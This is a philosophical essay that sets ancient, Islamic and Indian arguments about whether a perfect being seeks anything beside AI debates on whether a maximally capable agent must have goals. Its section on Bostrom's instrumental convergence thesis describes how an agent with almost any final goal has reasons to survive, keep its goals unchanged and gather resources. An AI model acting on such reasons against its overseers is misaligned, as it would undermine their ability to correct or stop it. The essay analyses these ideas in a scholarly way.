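# Must a maximally capable agent have goals? The arguments about perfect beings and advanced AI

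## What the question asks, and the ideas it needs

Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether a perfect being could want anything or have any reason to act. Writers on artificial intelligence now ask nearly the same thing about machines. One example raises both questions. Engineers switch on an agent that can bring about almost anything the laws of nature permit. It can cure diseases, dismantle factories, prove theorems or leave everything as it is. Nobody has given it an instruction. Must there be something it is trying to bring about? Some people think an agent this good at getting results must be pursuing one. Others think a mind that saw everything clearly would find nothing to pursue. Still others think the agent's abilities, however extensive, don't settle whether it has a goal.

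Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "goal". People in these debates use it to mean a want, a ranking of outcomes, or an aim that an observer ascribes to a thing to predict its behavior. An agent can have one of these without the others.

### Wants, rankings and ascribed aims

The familiar way to have a goal is to want something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) describes Nora, who desires tea. She tends to make some, finds her lack of it unpleasant, keeps thinking about it and judges that tea would be a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes her state a desire. On the most common theory, it is her tendency to do whatever she believes will get her tea. Rival theories appeal instead to pleasure, to tea seeming good to her, to the way it draws her attention or to a role in learning. In the thick sense used here, a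 desire is a want for something the agent does not yet have. It may be felt or merely functional, meaning an internal state that plays the role of a want. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) looks for functional wants in software agents that keep a running record of their memories in text. Its best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a sentence in that record stating that the agent desires something.

Decision theorists and economists use a thinner notion of a goal. They start from preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats as an agent's comparison between two items, rather than an attitude towards one. A goal in this thin sense is a ranking of outcomes that an agent's choices serve. An agent can have such a goal without lacking anything, since the present state of affairs may rank highest, and without feeling anything. In *Math for AI Safety*,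 the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) gives two ways to write down such a goal: as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events, or as a probability distribution over the observations that the agent works to receive. Levine's example is an animal whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. A chill counts as a surprise, so the animal acts to warm itself. The logarithm of those probabilities is a utility function, so the two notations are interchangeable for preferences about observations.

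A ranking can be incomplete. Someone can know which of five objects she likes best without ranking the other four against each other. A ranking can also be flat. An agent that is indifferent between every pair of outcomes has a complete and consistent ranking, but no choice satisfies that ranking better than any other. If a flat ranking counted as a goal, every agent would trivially have a goal, so a goal has to favour some outcomes over others.

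Ascribed aims are goals that an observer attributes to a thing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a method of prediction that he calls the intentional stance. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. The method works on people, most mammals, chess computers and even thermostats. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, credits a simple thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He concedes that the benefit of describing a thermostat this way is modest. Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, thinks the description adds nothing. A switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70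 explains all the thermostat's behaviour, so there is no need to treat 68 degrees as a goal.

An observer can ascribe an aim to the thermostat, and its switching serves a ranking that puts 68 degrees above 50. But it wants nothing, unless a theory of desire is so generous that a switch qualifies. Now consider a woman sitting in a warm room who has eaten well, finished her work and would change nothing. She also wants nothing for the moment, in the sense that she lacks nothing she would like to have. She may have what philosophers call standing desires, perhaps for a new pair of skates, which are having no effect on her now. Even without them she would still have a ranking, because she would refuse if someone offered to open the window in January. It is at least conceivable that a being could also have desires without a goal. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined beings that feel pleasure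 and displeasure at how things go but have no tendency to act at all. On his account they have desires, but they have no goal in the thin sense because they make no choices.

We can also ascribe an aim to something that has none. Dennett imagines explaining the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that the lectern will stay put is always correct, but it is worthless because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its desires to match.

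Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a similar problem for a formal measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues. By this measure, a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict it well by assuming it optimises for that goal. The measure gives sensible answers for a mouse in a maze with cheese. It is lowest if the mouse wanders at random and highest if the mouse takes the uniquely best route. If a stone replaces the mouse, random and optimal behaviour are the same, because the stone can only sit there. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues rules out goals that the system cannot affect, which may resolve the stone case. Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Whether the mouse "affects" that outcome depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. They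 conclude that goal-directedness is only a measure of how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property.

Dennett would agree with them only in part. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he held that a thing counts as an intentional system only relative to someone's attempt to explain and predict it. By 1981 he was emphasizing that, although people are free to adopt the stance or not, whether it succeeds is a matter of fact.

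This matters when a very capable agent sits idle. From outside it looks like the lectern, and an observer who says its goal is to sit idle will always be right but learn nothing. The woman in the armchair also looks idle until someone reaches for the window. An observer has to interfere to tell the two cases apart. When Levine rewires the thermostat to an air conditioner, it cools the room it was built to heat, and calls for more cooling as the room gets colder. The woman would get up and turn the air conditioner off. Interference gives limited evidence, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. For example, a man who opens the window in January may like the cold, or he may mistakenly believe it is summer.

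For present AI systems, the dispute is partly about what goes on inside them. Sceptics object that a trained system merely produces outputs that fit its inputs, as scored by a loss function (a measure of error that training reduces). *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) sets out the reply that this training could, as a by-product, produce internal states that function as beliefs, so whether it does is largely an empirical question.

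### Bostrom's two theses

The AI side of the debate usually starts from two claims in Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). They concern final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently of each other, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't require wisdom or a proper response to every good reason. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future in the normal way except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday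 over a slight pain on any other day. He may be irrational, but if he plans superbly, he is still highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory for complicated motives. An agent may not count as having a motive unless the motive is connected to its decision-making. A mind that can rewrite itself may not be able to keep every combination of intelligence and motive. For example, one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also claims only that the pairings are logically possible, not that engineers would find each one easy to build.

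According to the orthogonality thesis, for more or less every level of intelligence and every final goal, there could be an agent with both. This leaves open whether an intelligent agent must have a final goal at all.

The orthogonality thesis still counts against the view that every superintelligence must end in quiescence, the state of an agent that seeks no further outcome. If a superintelligence could have the final goal of making paperclips, that view is false, though it may be true that every superintelligence must have some goal. So a believer in inevitable quiescence has to deny orthogonality at the highest levels of intelligence or argue that the words "more or less" in the thesis allow an exception. The most likely support for this position is the caveat about minds that rewrite themselves.

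The other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same means, even if their final goals differ. Bostrom argues that some things would help an agent in many different situations, whichever of a wide range of final goals it had. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi could calculate more of them if it had more computers and survived longer.

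He adds conditions here too. The argument that an agent will try to survive assumes that its final goal extends into the future. An agent may have little use for more intelligence of its own, such as when it has good advisers; a sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock. Agents sometimes have reason to change their final goals, for instance to make their promises credible to trading partners. Expansion may not be worthwhile if rivals of similar power have already taken the available resources.

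None of these reasons involves feeling a desire. Stephen Omohundro, whose two papers of 2008 started the discussion, wrote of "basic drives" in AI systems, but Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't call those reasons a drive.

Under the convergence thesis, an agent has reason to survive and gather resources if it has a final goal from the wide range Bostrom has in mind. If it has no final goal, survival and resources would serve no purpose for it, and the thesis gives it no reason to do anything. Using the thesis to show that advanced AI will have goals would therefore be circular, because the thesis already assumes a goal. That conclusion needs separate support, such as the argument that an agent will end up worse off if its choices do not fit a consistent ranking.

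### Perfect beings and maximally capable agents

The older debate is about a perfect being, which has every perfection to the highest possible degree. These perfections usually include unlimited power, unlimited knowledge and complete self-sufficiency. Readers can assess the arguments about such a being without believing that it exists. A self-sufficient being depends on nothing else for its existence, nature or happiness. A timeless being has no beginning, end or place in time, and its life has no before and after. An immutable being cannot change, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Immutability* defines more exactly as being incapable of real or intrinsic change. Such a being could still gain a new worshipper, because that change is in the worshipper. An impassible being is one that nothing outside it can move, affect or cause to suffer.

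Theologians often assert these attributes together, but a being could have some without the others. A timeless being must be immutable, because change requires a before and an after, but an immutable being could last through all of time without changing. A being that changed its mind without outside influence would be impassible but mutable, while one whose grief for the world never varied would be immutable but passible.

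Impassibility is the hardest of these attributes to define. According to *Hartshorne and Creel on Impassibility*, the philosopher Richard Creel finds eight uses of the word, which he sorts by whether they concern a being's nature, will, knowledge or feeling. A theologian could therefore hold that nothing outside God alters what God wills and still accept that God's knowledge depends on what creatures do. Impassibility may not exclude all emotion, either. Scrutton (2008), in *God, emotion and impassibility*, draws on a distinction in Augustine and Thomas Aquinas between passions, which come over a person involuntarily, and affections, which are voluntary and belong to the intellect. A being immune to passions might still have affections, which matters for the question of goals because a calm, deliberate love of something could lead it to rank outcomes without being a craving.

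A maximally capable agent is less than any of this. It is as good at achieving outcomes as the laws of nature allow, but it is still finite, needs energy, and could be destroyed. Bostrom notes that even a superintelligence that sent self-copying probes in every direction could never reach some distant regions, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

The agent's knowledge has limits too. McCarthy imagines robots inside Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The robots know the physics of their world completely and have a full record of its starting state. But any simulation they run is slower than the world, so they never catch up with the present, let alone predict the future. No cleverer general method would help, because a robot that had one could predict its own action and then do something else, which would make the prediction wrong.

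An argument based on a perfect being's lack of needs therefore does not automatically apply to a machine. Applying it requires checking, for each of the being's attributes, whether a machine could share it.

### The claims under test

About the agent that the engineers switched on, people make three competing claims:

- Capable minds converge on goal-directedness. As capability rises, an agent's choices come to serve some ranking of outcomes, whichever ranking that is.
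- Capable minds converge on quiescence. The agent ends up seeking no further outcome. It may be inert, or it may be active without aiming at anything beyond the activity, like someone humming.
- Capability fixes neither. There could be maximally capable agents of both kinds, and something else, such as the way their makers built them, decides which kind appears.

Both convergence claims have a strong version, on which the result is inevitable, and a weaker one, on which it is usual. A single possible counterexample refutes the strong version. Supporting the weaker one requires evidence about how minds actually come about.

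The two convergence claims can also look more opposed than they are. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence will value contemplation or the renunciation of material things, though he allows that people might deliberately build one that does. Such a machine would want nothing it lacked, so a believer in quiescence might cite it as an example. But it would also have a final goal, its own contemplation, so a believer in goal-directedness could cite it just as fairly. Its response to a threatened interruption would help decide between these interpretations. If it acts to protect its contemplation, it ranks outcomes, and by Bostrom's argument about means, it then has a reason to acquire whatever it needs for that protection.

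## The argument that a perfect being lacks nothing and so seeks nothing

A machine that valued its own contemplation would still have to worry about power cuts. A perfect being would not, because nothing outside it could interrupt it. Several philosophers have gone further and argued that a perfect being would want nothing at all, and would never act in order to bring something about. Their main argument is this:

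1. Whoever desires something lacks the thing desired.
2. A perfect being lacks nothing.
3. So a perfect being desires nothing.
4. Whoever acts for an end desires that end.
5. So a perfect being does not act for ends.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject line 1, 2 or 4. Plato made the claim about desire and applied it to the gods, and many centuries later Avicenna and Spinoza drew the conclusion about acting for ends.

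### Plato on desire and lack

The claim that desire implies lack comes from the *Symposium*, which W.R.M. Lamb translated in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3* (1925). Guests at a party give speeches praising Love, whom they take to be a god. Socrates asks the poet Agathon whether someone who desires a thing already has it. Agathon answers "probably not", but Socrates wants him to say "necessarily not". He argues that a tall man cannot wish to be tall, nor a strong man to be strong, because each already has the quality, whether he wishes it or not. Socrates concludes that Love must lack beautiful and good things because Love desires them.

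Socrates then reports a conversation with Diotima, a wise woman who had corrected the same mistake in him. Everyone agrees that the gods are happy, she said, and happy people are those who possess good and beautiful things. Love lacks these things, so he is not a god. He is a spirit halfway between gods and mortals, the child of Poverty and Resource, who schemes to get whatever is beautiful. Likewise, no god seeks wisdom, because the gods are already wise.

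Diotima adds that the ignorant don't seek wisdom either, because they are satisfied with themselves and don't notice that they lack it. On her account, then, desire requires both a lack and some awareness of it. A being may seek nothing because it has everything or because it doesn't know what it is missing, so the fact that a mind seeks nothing doesn't by itself show that it is wise.

In the *Timaeus*, Plato describes a god who makes the world because he is good and does not begrudge anything its share of goodness. This god lacks nothing but still acts for a purpose. Plato therefore accepted something like the first three lines of the argument but not the last two.

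### Avicenna and Spinoza on acting for a purpose

Avicenna, the Persian philosopher who died in 1037, connected having a purpose with lacking something. *Avicenna's account of Creation by Divine Voluntary Emanation* (Swanstrom 2017) reconstructs his reasoning from a distinction between acting by nature, acting voluntarily and acting with an intention. Fire spreads by nature, since it neither knows what it does nor consents to it. An agent acts voluntarily if it knows what it is doing and consents to it, and by consent Avicenna means that nothing in the agent's essence resists the act. In Swanstrom's example, a dog that barks in its sleep, then wakes and looks for the dog that barked, did not bark voluntarily.

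Avicenna held that to act with an intention, an agent must aim at something distinct from itself, form the intention, and stand to benefit. People who set out to learn a language, for instance, expect to get a good grade, impress someone, or translate a text that interests them. God cannot benefit in this way, because a purpose completes whoever acts for it and God is already complete. Avicenna also held that God is simple, meaning that God has no parts and performs only one act of will. God already wills his own existence, so aiming at the world would require a second act.

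Unlike a fire, Avicenna's God knows that the world comes from him and approves of it. By understanding his own goodness, he understands which other things could exist and that it would be good if they did. For him, knowing, willing and doing are one act, which produces a single immaterial intellect. From that intellect come further intellects, the heavenly spheres and eventually the earth. Avicenna calls the world a concomitant of God, which means that it follows necessarily from God but God does not depend on it. Swanstrom borrows the scholar Rahim Acar's comparison to friends, whose help for each other follows from their friendship but doesn't make them friends. Avicenna calls creation generous because he defines generosity as giving what is fitting without pursuing a desire or expecting anything back.

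Thomas Aquinas, and more recently Beatrice Zedler, took Avicenna to mean that God produces the world by natural necessity. Swanstrom thinks Zedler mistakes Avicenna's denial that God has an intention for a denial that he has a will. Avicenna's definitions support Swanstrom. But she also accepts that this God's will could not have been different, and it is hard to see how such a will could make a choice. If Avicenna's God makes no choices, he can approve of the world and still have no goal, even in the thin sense.

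Six centuries later, Spinoza made a similar argument with less interest in preserving traditional religion. His *Ethics* (1677) defines God as an absolutely infinite being and holds that everything else exists in God. In his view, all things follow necessarily from God's nature, and God is free only in the sense that nothing else determines what he does.

In the appendix to the first part, Spinoza attacks the belief that God acts for ends. He first explains why people hold it. They are born ignorant of the causes of things but aware that they want what is useful to them. They find eyes for seeing, herbs and animals for eating, the sun for light and the sea for breeding fish, and since they did not make these things, they suppose that someone made them for human use. If a stone falls from a roof and kills a man, they ask why the wind was blowing just then and why he was walking that way. They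 keep asking until they can take refuge in the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the sanctuary of ignorance".

This explanation doesn't refute the belief, since people can hold a true belief for bad reasons. Spinoza's direct argument is that if God acts for an object, "he necessarily desires something which he lacks". He also argues that divine purposes would reverse the order of perfection. The things God produces immediately are the most perfect, he says, and those that need many intermediate causes are less perfect. If God made the earlier things as means to the later ones, the later ones would have to be the best. Someone who believes in divine purposes can deny that perfection decreases along the chain, so Spinoza's case depends mainly on the argument from lack.

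Spinoza knew the usual reply to this argument. Theologians distinguished acting to fill a want from acting to make other things resemble oneself, and said that God does only the second. Aquinas defends a version of this. Spinoza responds that these theologians also say God made everything for his own sake. Before creation, God had only himself to act for. So, Spinoza concludes, God must have lacked whatever he created the means to get.

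Acting for the sake of something does not imply lacking it. People act to get things they want, but they also act for the sake of someone they already have. A woman who repairs her father's boat for his sake is not trying to obtain a father. Likewise, if God made the world for his own sake, Spinoza would need a further argument to show that God lacked something.

### The argument from change

Another of Plato's arguments about the gods doesn't mention desire. In the *Republic* (translated in 1930), Socrates is deciding which stories poets may tell in an ideal city, and he wants to ban those in which gods change shape. Homer has gods visiting cities disguised as strangers, and Aeschylus has Hera begging for alms dressed as a priestess. Socrates argues that no god would change shape.

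Anything that changes, he says, is either changed by something else or changes itself. The better a thing's condition, the less other things change it. Food, drink and hard work have least effect on the healthiest body, and sun and wind on the strongest plant. The same is true of the bravest and wisest soul, and of well-made houses, tools and clothes. A god is in the best possible condition in every way, so other things are least likely to change him. He lacks no beauty or excellence, so he could only change himself for the worse, and nobody willingly makes himself worse. Therefore each god keeps his own form forever.

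Plato's examples show that excellent things are hard to alter, but he needs to show that a god cannot be altered at all. Even the strongest oak loses its leaves. A defender can answer that a god is perfect and not merely excellent, but then the conclusion depends on what perfection means, and the examples don't support it.

Plato's claim that a perfect thing could change only for the worse leaves out changes that make it neither better nor worse. A pianist playing a piece perfectly moves from one note to the next without correcting any fault, and she would play less well if she held a single chord to avoid changing. To exclude changes like hers, Plato would have to show that there is only one best condition and that it cannot be a sequence. He is also wrong that nobody willingly accepts a worse condition, since people donate kidneys. Plato could reply that donors become better in the soul,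 but then accepting the loss is an improvement, and a god might have reason to do the same.

If the argument succeeds, it shows that a perfect being cannot change, but not that it has no goals, because a being could favour the same outcomes for ever. Earlier in the same discussion, Socrates says that god is good and therefore causes good things for human beings, though not evils. A little later he asks whether a god would lie. People find lies useful against enemies, for restraining a friend who has gone mad, and for filling gaps in what they know about the distant past. A god has no enemies to fear, no mad friends and no gaps in his knowledge, so he has no motive to lie. Here Plato rules out only the motives that come from need or weakness, and god still causes good things because he is good.

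### Aristotle's mover and the gods of Epicurus

Aristotle believed that the heavens turn in circles forever, and that a perfect being must keep them turning without itself moving. In *Metaphysics*, he explains that such a being could cause motion by being loved. On his account, the outermost heaven moves because it loves the mover, roughly as a person may cross a room to look at a painting while the painting stays on the wall.

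Aristotle distinguishes acting for the sake of an aim from acting for the sake of a beneficiary. He says that an unchanging thing can be an aim but not a beneficiary, so his mover is the aim of other things' motion and gains nothing from it. He compares the universe to an army, whose good lies partly in its order but mostly in its general, because the order depends on the general. The comparison is loose, because a general gives orders and the mover does not.

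The mover's activity is thinking. If it thought nothing, it would be no more impressive than a man asleep. If something else determined its thinking, it would have only a capacity to think, which that other thing would have to activate, and it would not be the best thing there is. It must also think about the best thing, since some things are better not seen. It doesn't change subjects, because any change would be for the worse, as Plato had said. The best thing is the mover itself, so it thinks about itself, and its thinking is "a thinking of thinking".

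Aristotle sees a difficulty in this, because knowledge and perception always seem to be of something else, and of themselves only incidentally. He answers that in theoretical knowledge of things without matter, the thought and its object are the same. He regards the resulting life as a pleasure, like the best life that people enjoy for short periods, except that it never stops.

The *Metaphysics* describes this life in terms of thought and pleasure. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle reaches a similar description by ruling out the alternatives. Everyone supposes that the gods are supremely happy, but Aristotle argues that they would look absurd making contracts and returning deposits. They can hardly be brave, since they face no dangers, or generous, since it is unclear to whom they would give and strange to imagine them with money. Praising them for self-control would be tasteless, since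 they have no bad appetites. Yet they are alive, so they must be active, and we can't suppose that they sleep for ever like Endymion. If a living being neither acts nor makes anything, only contemplation is left. Contemplation has no aim beyond itself, unlike politics and war, which aim at things such as honour or peace.

This is partly convincing, since courage needs danger and many of the virtues are ways of coping with human circumstances. But Aristotle asks whom the gods would give to, and they could give to us. Near the end of the same chapter, he says that if the gods care about human affairs, as people think they do, it would be reasonable for them to reward those who love reason most. He doesn't assert that the gods care, but he doesn't treat the idea as absurd, as he does the idea of a god returning deposits.

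Aristotle has a more general reason for thinking that a perfect thing does not act. In *On the Heavens*, he tries to explain why some heavenly bodies have more complicated motions than others. One man is healthy without any exercise, another after a short walk, and a third only if he runs, wrestles and trains hard. In the same way, the best thing has its good without acting, the next best reaches it by a single simple action, and those further away need more. He argues that action always involves an end and a means to it, whereas the perfect thing is itself the end. This argument is related to the argument from lack, but it relies on the structure of action rather than on feelings of want. It has the same weakness, because a being with nothing left to do for its own good may still have plenty it could do for the good of something else.

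Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, agreed that the gods are happy and took this to mean that nothing disturbs them. He wrote that a blessed and immortal being has no troubles and causes none to others, so it feels neither anger nor gratitude, which he considered signs of weakness. He concluded that people have no reason to fear the gods or bargain with them. He also held that the world needs no maker, since atoms moving through empty space account for it.

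The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, turned this into a challenge in *On the Nature of Things*. He asked what our gratitude could give immortal beings that would lead them to do anything for us, and what new thing could have tempted them to change how they lived after so long at peace. People welcome change when their old conditions hurt them, he argued, but these beings had never known distress. He also asked what harm it would have done us not to be made. People who are alive have reason to want to stay alive, but someone who never existed would not miss it.

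Lucretius's question about novelty works only against gods who lived for ages without a world and then began to make one. It doesn't apply to Avicenna's view that the world has always existed, since on that view there was no earlier peace to give up. The question also assumes that only discontent can make a change attractive. His question about us is harder to answer, since before the creation there was nobody waiting for the benefit. A god might still think a world with happy people is better than one without them, but then he would be creating it because it is better, not to benefit anyone.

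### Three ways to have no goals

These philosophers agree that a perfect being has no unfinished business, but they describe quite different lives.

The gods of Epicurus enjoy themselves and leave everything else alone. If they vanished, the atoms would move just as they do now. But the gods need not be inert, since a pleasant life may involve a good deal of activity.

Aristotle's mover never stops thinking, and it has no aim outside its own thought. On his theory, all motion in the heavens still depends on it, although it isn't trying to move anything.

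Spinoza's God causes everything that exists but has no purpose for any of it. Earthquakes and diseases follow from his nature just as good harvests do, and he doesn't send them as punishments. Avicenna's God is somewhat similar because he too produces a world without aiming at it, but he also knows and approves of what he produces, in a way that Avicenna compares to generosity.

A being without goals may therefore still act, perhaps more than anything else does, and other things may not be safe from its effects. Among these beings, only the gods of Epicurus leave human beings alone. They do so because of what Epicurus thought a happy life involves, and the absence of a goal wouldn't guarantee it.

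We can say, as a critic might, that the goal of Aristotle's mover is its own contemplation, but we learn no more about what it will do than if we said that the lectern's goal is to stay put. An observer could check whether the woman in the armchair has a goal by opening the window. Nobody can test the mover this way, because nothing can disturb it. Aristotle also says that it could not be otherwise than it is, so it never chooses contemplation over something else.

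### Wanting to keep things, and wanting good for others

To succeed, the argument from lack needs a single meaning of "desire" on which people desire only what they lack and acting for an end requires a desire. If a desire is always for something the agent does not yet have, the first claim is true by definition, but the second is no longer obvious. A man leaning on a door to keep it shut has an end, and the door is already shut. If instead anyone who acts for an end counts as desiring it, then the man does desire that the door be shut, and it is no longer obvious that people desire only what they lack.

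Plato saw the problem about the door, or one very like it. Healthy people say that they want to be healthy, and rich people say that they want to be rich. Socrates replies that they already have health and riches, whether they want them or not, so they must want to have them in the future as well, and nobody has future health or riches yet. On this account, the man at the door wants it to be shut in a minute's time, which is something he does not yet have.

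This protects the claim that desire implies lack, but it raises a problem about the gods. A god who lives through time does not yet have tomorrow's happiness. If that counts as lacking it, then even a perfectly happy god lacks something, and could want it and work for it.

Diotima's contrast between mortal and divine things offers an answer. She says mortal things last only by replacing what they lose. We lose and replace hair, flesh, bones, opinions and pleasures, and we study to restore knowledge we have forgotten. The divine stays exactly the same for ever, so a god does not need to do anything today to be happy tomorrow. Besides, Socrates said that a strong man cannot wish to be strong because he is strong whether he wishes it or not, and the same reasoning applies to a future that is certain.

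The drawback is that the argument now depends on the god's happiness being impossible to lose. On Plato's account, a being that was completely satisfied today but could be injured tomorrow would still have something to want.

The objection does not apply to a timeless being. Spinoza says that time cannot explain God's eternity, even if we imagine the time as having no beginning or end. A timeless being has no future, so if wanting to keep what one has is always a wish about the future, as Socrates says, such a being cannot want to keep anything.

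But our attachment to what we have probably doesn't all concern the future. A man listening to the last bar of a quartet just before he loses his hearing wants to be hearing it. It would be odd to explain this as a wish about a later time, when he will be deaf. A defender of Plato could reply that the man enjoys the music but doesn't, strictly speaking, desire it. That may be right, but then the argument shows less than it seemed to, because a timeless being could still enjoy, love or approve of what it has. Aristotle's mover takes pleasure in its thinking, and Avicenna's God loves himself. If that love includes favouring one state of affairs over others, the being ranks outcomes even if it has no desires, and the only remaining question is whether it ever makes a choice that serves the ranking.

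Timelessness does not help when the desire is for someone else's good. If a god wants a sick child to recover, the child lacks health. The god lacks something only in the sense that what it wants has not yet happened, and that is not obviously a defect in the god.

Avicenna replied that the child's recovery is either better for the god or makes no difference to him. If it is better for him, it completes him, and he was not perfect. If it makes no difference, he has no more reason to heal the child than to leave it ill. Muslim theologians argued over this for centuries. The Mu'tazilites, a rationalist school, held that God created people for their benefit and gained nothing from it. Ibn Taymiyya, who died in 1328, thought this made no sense, because anyone who acts for a wise purpose gets some satisfaction or praise from it. Avicenna had concluded that God has no purposes, but Ibn Taymiyya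 concluded that God has always been acting on purposes he loves. On his view, God is self-sufficient because he needs no help in achieving them, and constant purposeful activity is part of what makes him perfect.

Avicenna's dilemma is strong only if every reason to act is a reason to improve one's own condition. That seems false of people. A nurse may work to save a patient she will never see again without thinking that his survival would improve her own condition. She may feel better if he lives, but only because she already cared about him.

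She can be disappointed, however, and this part of the argument from lack is the hardest to answer. If the patient dies, she has not got what she wanted, and she could not have guaranteed it. To that extent, her caring makes her dependent on events. A being with unlimited power would not be dependent in this way, because if it wanted the patient to live, he would live.

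## Acting without desire in Indian philosophy

Unlimited power would protect a being from disappointment, but it doesn't explain why the being would want anything. Indian philosophers argued for centuries about a creator who already had everything he wished for. They also had a human case to consider, the Buddha. By tradition, he ended his craving at about thirty-five and then taught across northern India for forty-five years, although he lacked unlimited power and some people ignored his teaching.

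### A creator at play

The Brahma Sutra is a collection of very short aphorisms from the early centuries CE. Philosophers of the Vedanta school wrote long commentaries on it, defending the view that Brahman, the supreme reality, causes the world. Aphorism 2.1.32 gives an opponent's objection that Brahman can't be the cause, because creating something requires a motive. Herman (1971), in *Indian Theodicy*, calls this difficulty "the creator paradox". If Brahman made the world for a purpose, the argument from lack implies that he was not perfect. If he had no purpose, he did not act at all, since every action has a purpose. Avicenna and Spinoza would have rejected this second step. The opponent also rejects the possibility that Brahman acted like someone in a frenzy, because Brahman is omniscient.

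Aphorism 2.1.33 answers that creation is only *lila*, of the kind seen in ordinary life. Translators usually put "play" or "sport", though the word suggests ease and freedom from compulsion more than silliness. Sankara, writing in the eighth century, explains it in *Vedanta Sutras* with two comparisons. Princes who have no unfulfilled desires still go to places of amusement, for no purpose beyond the amusement. People also breathe for no further purpose, because it is their nature. He adds that making a world looks like hard work to us but is easy for a being of unlimited power.

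Sankara expects someone to reply that the princes may have a "subtle motive" for their games, such as relieving boredom. He allows that this is possible, but says that the Lord can have no such motive because, according to scripture, all his wishes are fulfilled. But the princes were meant to show that someone who has everything can still act. If the princes have hidden motives, the example doesn't show this, and Sankara has only scripture to rely on.

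Comparing creation to breathing also leads to a different conclusion from comparing it to a prince's play. If creation is like breathing, it has no goal, but the creator doesn't choose it either, since breathing is mostly involuntary. A prince does choose to play, so if creation is like his game, we can ask why the creator chose it.

Sankara also gives an answer that depends on his own metaphysics. He thinks only Brahman ultimately exists. The created world is an appearance that ignorance produces, so strictly speaking there was never an act of creation to need a motive. That leaves the question of why there is an appearance at all. A later commentator replied that ignorance naturally has effects, without needing a purpose.

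### Kumarila and the fool

Kumarila (around 660, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila*) belonged to the Mimamsa school, which interpreted the Vedas and the rituals they command. He revered the Vedas but did not believe in a creator. According to *Jaina Philosophy Historical Outline*, he argued that even a fool does nothing without a purpose, and asked what purpose an omnipotent and merciful God could have had in making a world so full of misery.

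Kumarila had also considered play in his main work, the *Shlokavarttika*. He argues that a creator who acted to amuse himself can't have been contented beforehand, and that so much work would be exhausting rather than amusing. Sankara's remark about unlimited power answers the point about exhaustion. Whether play also answers the point about contentment depends on what sort of explanation it is.

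Ramanuja, in *Vedanta Sutras*, says that Brahman's motive is sport. He compares Brahman to a great king who rules the whole earth and plays ball only to amuse himself. *For Glory and for Sport* (2022) defends the Vedanta view by comparing it with the view of the Christian philosopher Jonathan Edwards, who held that God created the world for his own glory. If play is an end, the creator has the kind of purpose Kumarila demanded, and he has a goal in the thin sense because he ranks playing above not playing. Ramanuja then has to explain how a complete being could gain from a game. Elsewhere he distinguishes being fulfilled from enjoying particular pleasures. God would be complete without a world, but he can still enjoy one. This seems right about people, too. A contented woman can enjoy a joke without having lacked anything before she heard it.

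Play might instead be a by-product of joy. Madhva, a thirteenth-century Vedantin, compares creation to the singing and dancing of someone overcome with joy. Such a person has no purpose and acts, if anything, from an excess rather than a lack. This is a better reply to the argument from lack than Ramanuja's, since it doesn't have to identify anything that the dancer seeks.

It also shows that Kumarila's premise, taken literally, is false, since people hum, doodle and drum their fingers without a purpose. Kumarila could answer that these acts are trivial, and that nobody builds a temple without a purpose. Sankara would reply that creating a world is trivial for a being of unlimited power. But a person who hums often doesn't notice, and may stop when someone points it out, while an omniscient being notices everything it does. If it could stop and doesn't, it has at least decided to continue,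 and Kumarila can ask what the decision was for. To avoid this, a defender has to say that the creator could not stop, which returns to the comparison with breathing.

According to *Karma Mimansa*, Mimamsa philosophers also objected that if God's eternal will moved the atoms, creation would never cease. Vedantins believe that worlds periodically dissolve and begin again. The comparison with breathing helps explain this cycle, because breath goes in and out by nature, without any change of purpose.

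Calling creation play might only move its purpose back a step. Herman points out that once people tell us they are playing a game, it is silly to ask what the game is for, but we can still ask why they decided to play. A man bouncing a ball against a wall may have no aim beyond bouncing it, but he wanted to play before he started, and playing satisfied that desire. This argument works against Ramanuja's king, who presumably decided to play, but less well against Madhva's dancer, who need not have decided to dance.

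Herman is mainly interested in blame. In his example, the neighbours complain that the bouncing keeps their baby awake and cracks their walls, and the person bouncing can't excuse himself by saying that he had no purpose. The Vedantins replied separately to complaints about suffering. In aphorism 2.1.34, they argue that God is neither cruel nor biased, because he makes each world to suit what its inhabitants did in earlier lives. Sankara compares him to rain, which helps both rice and barley grow, while the seeds determine which plant comes up.

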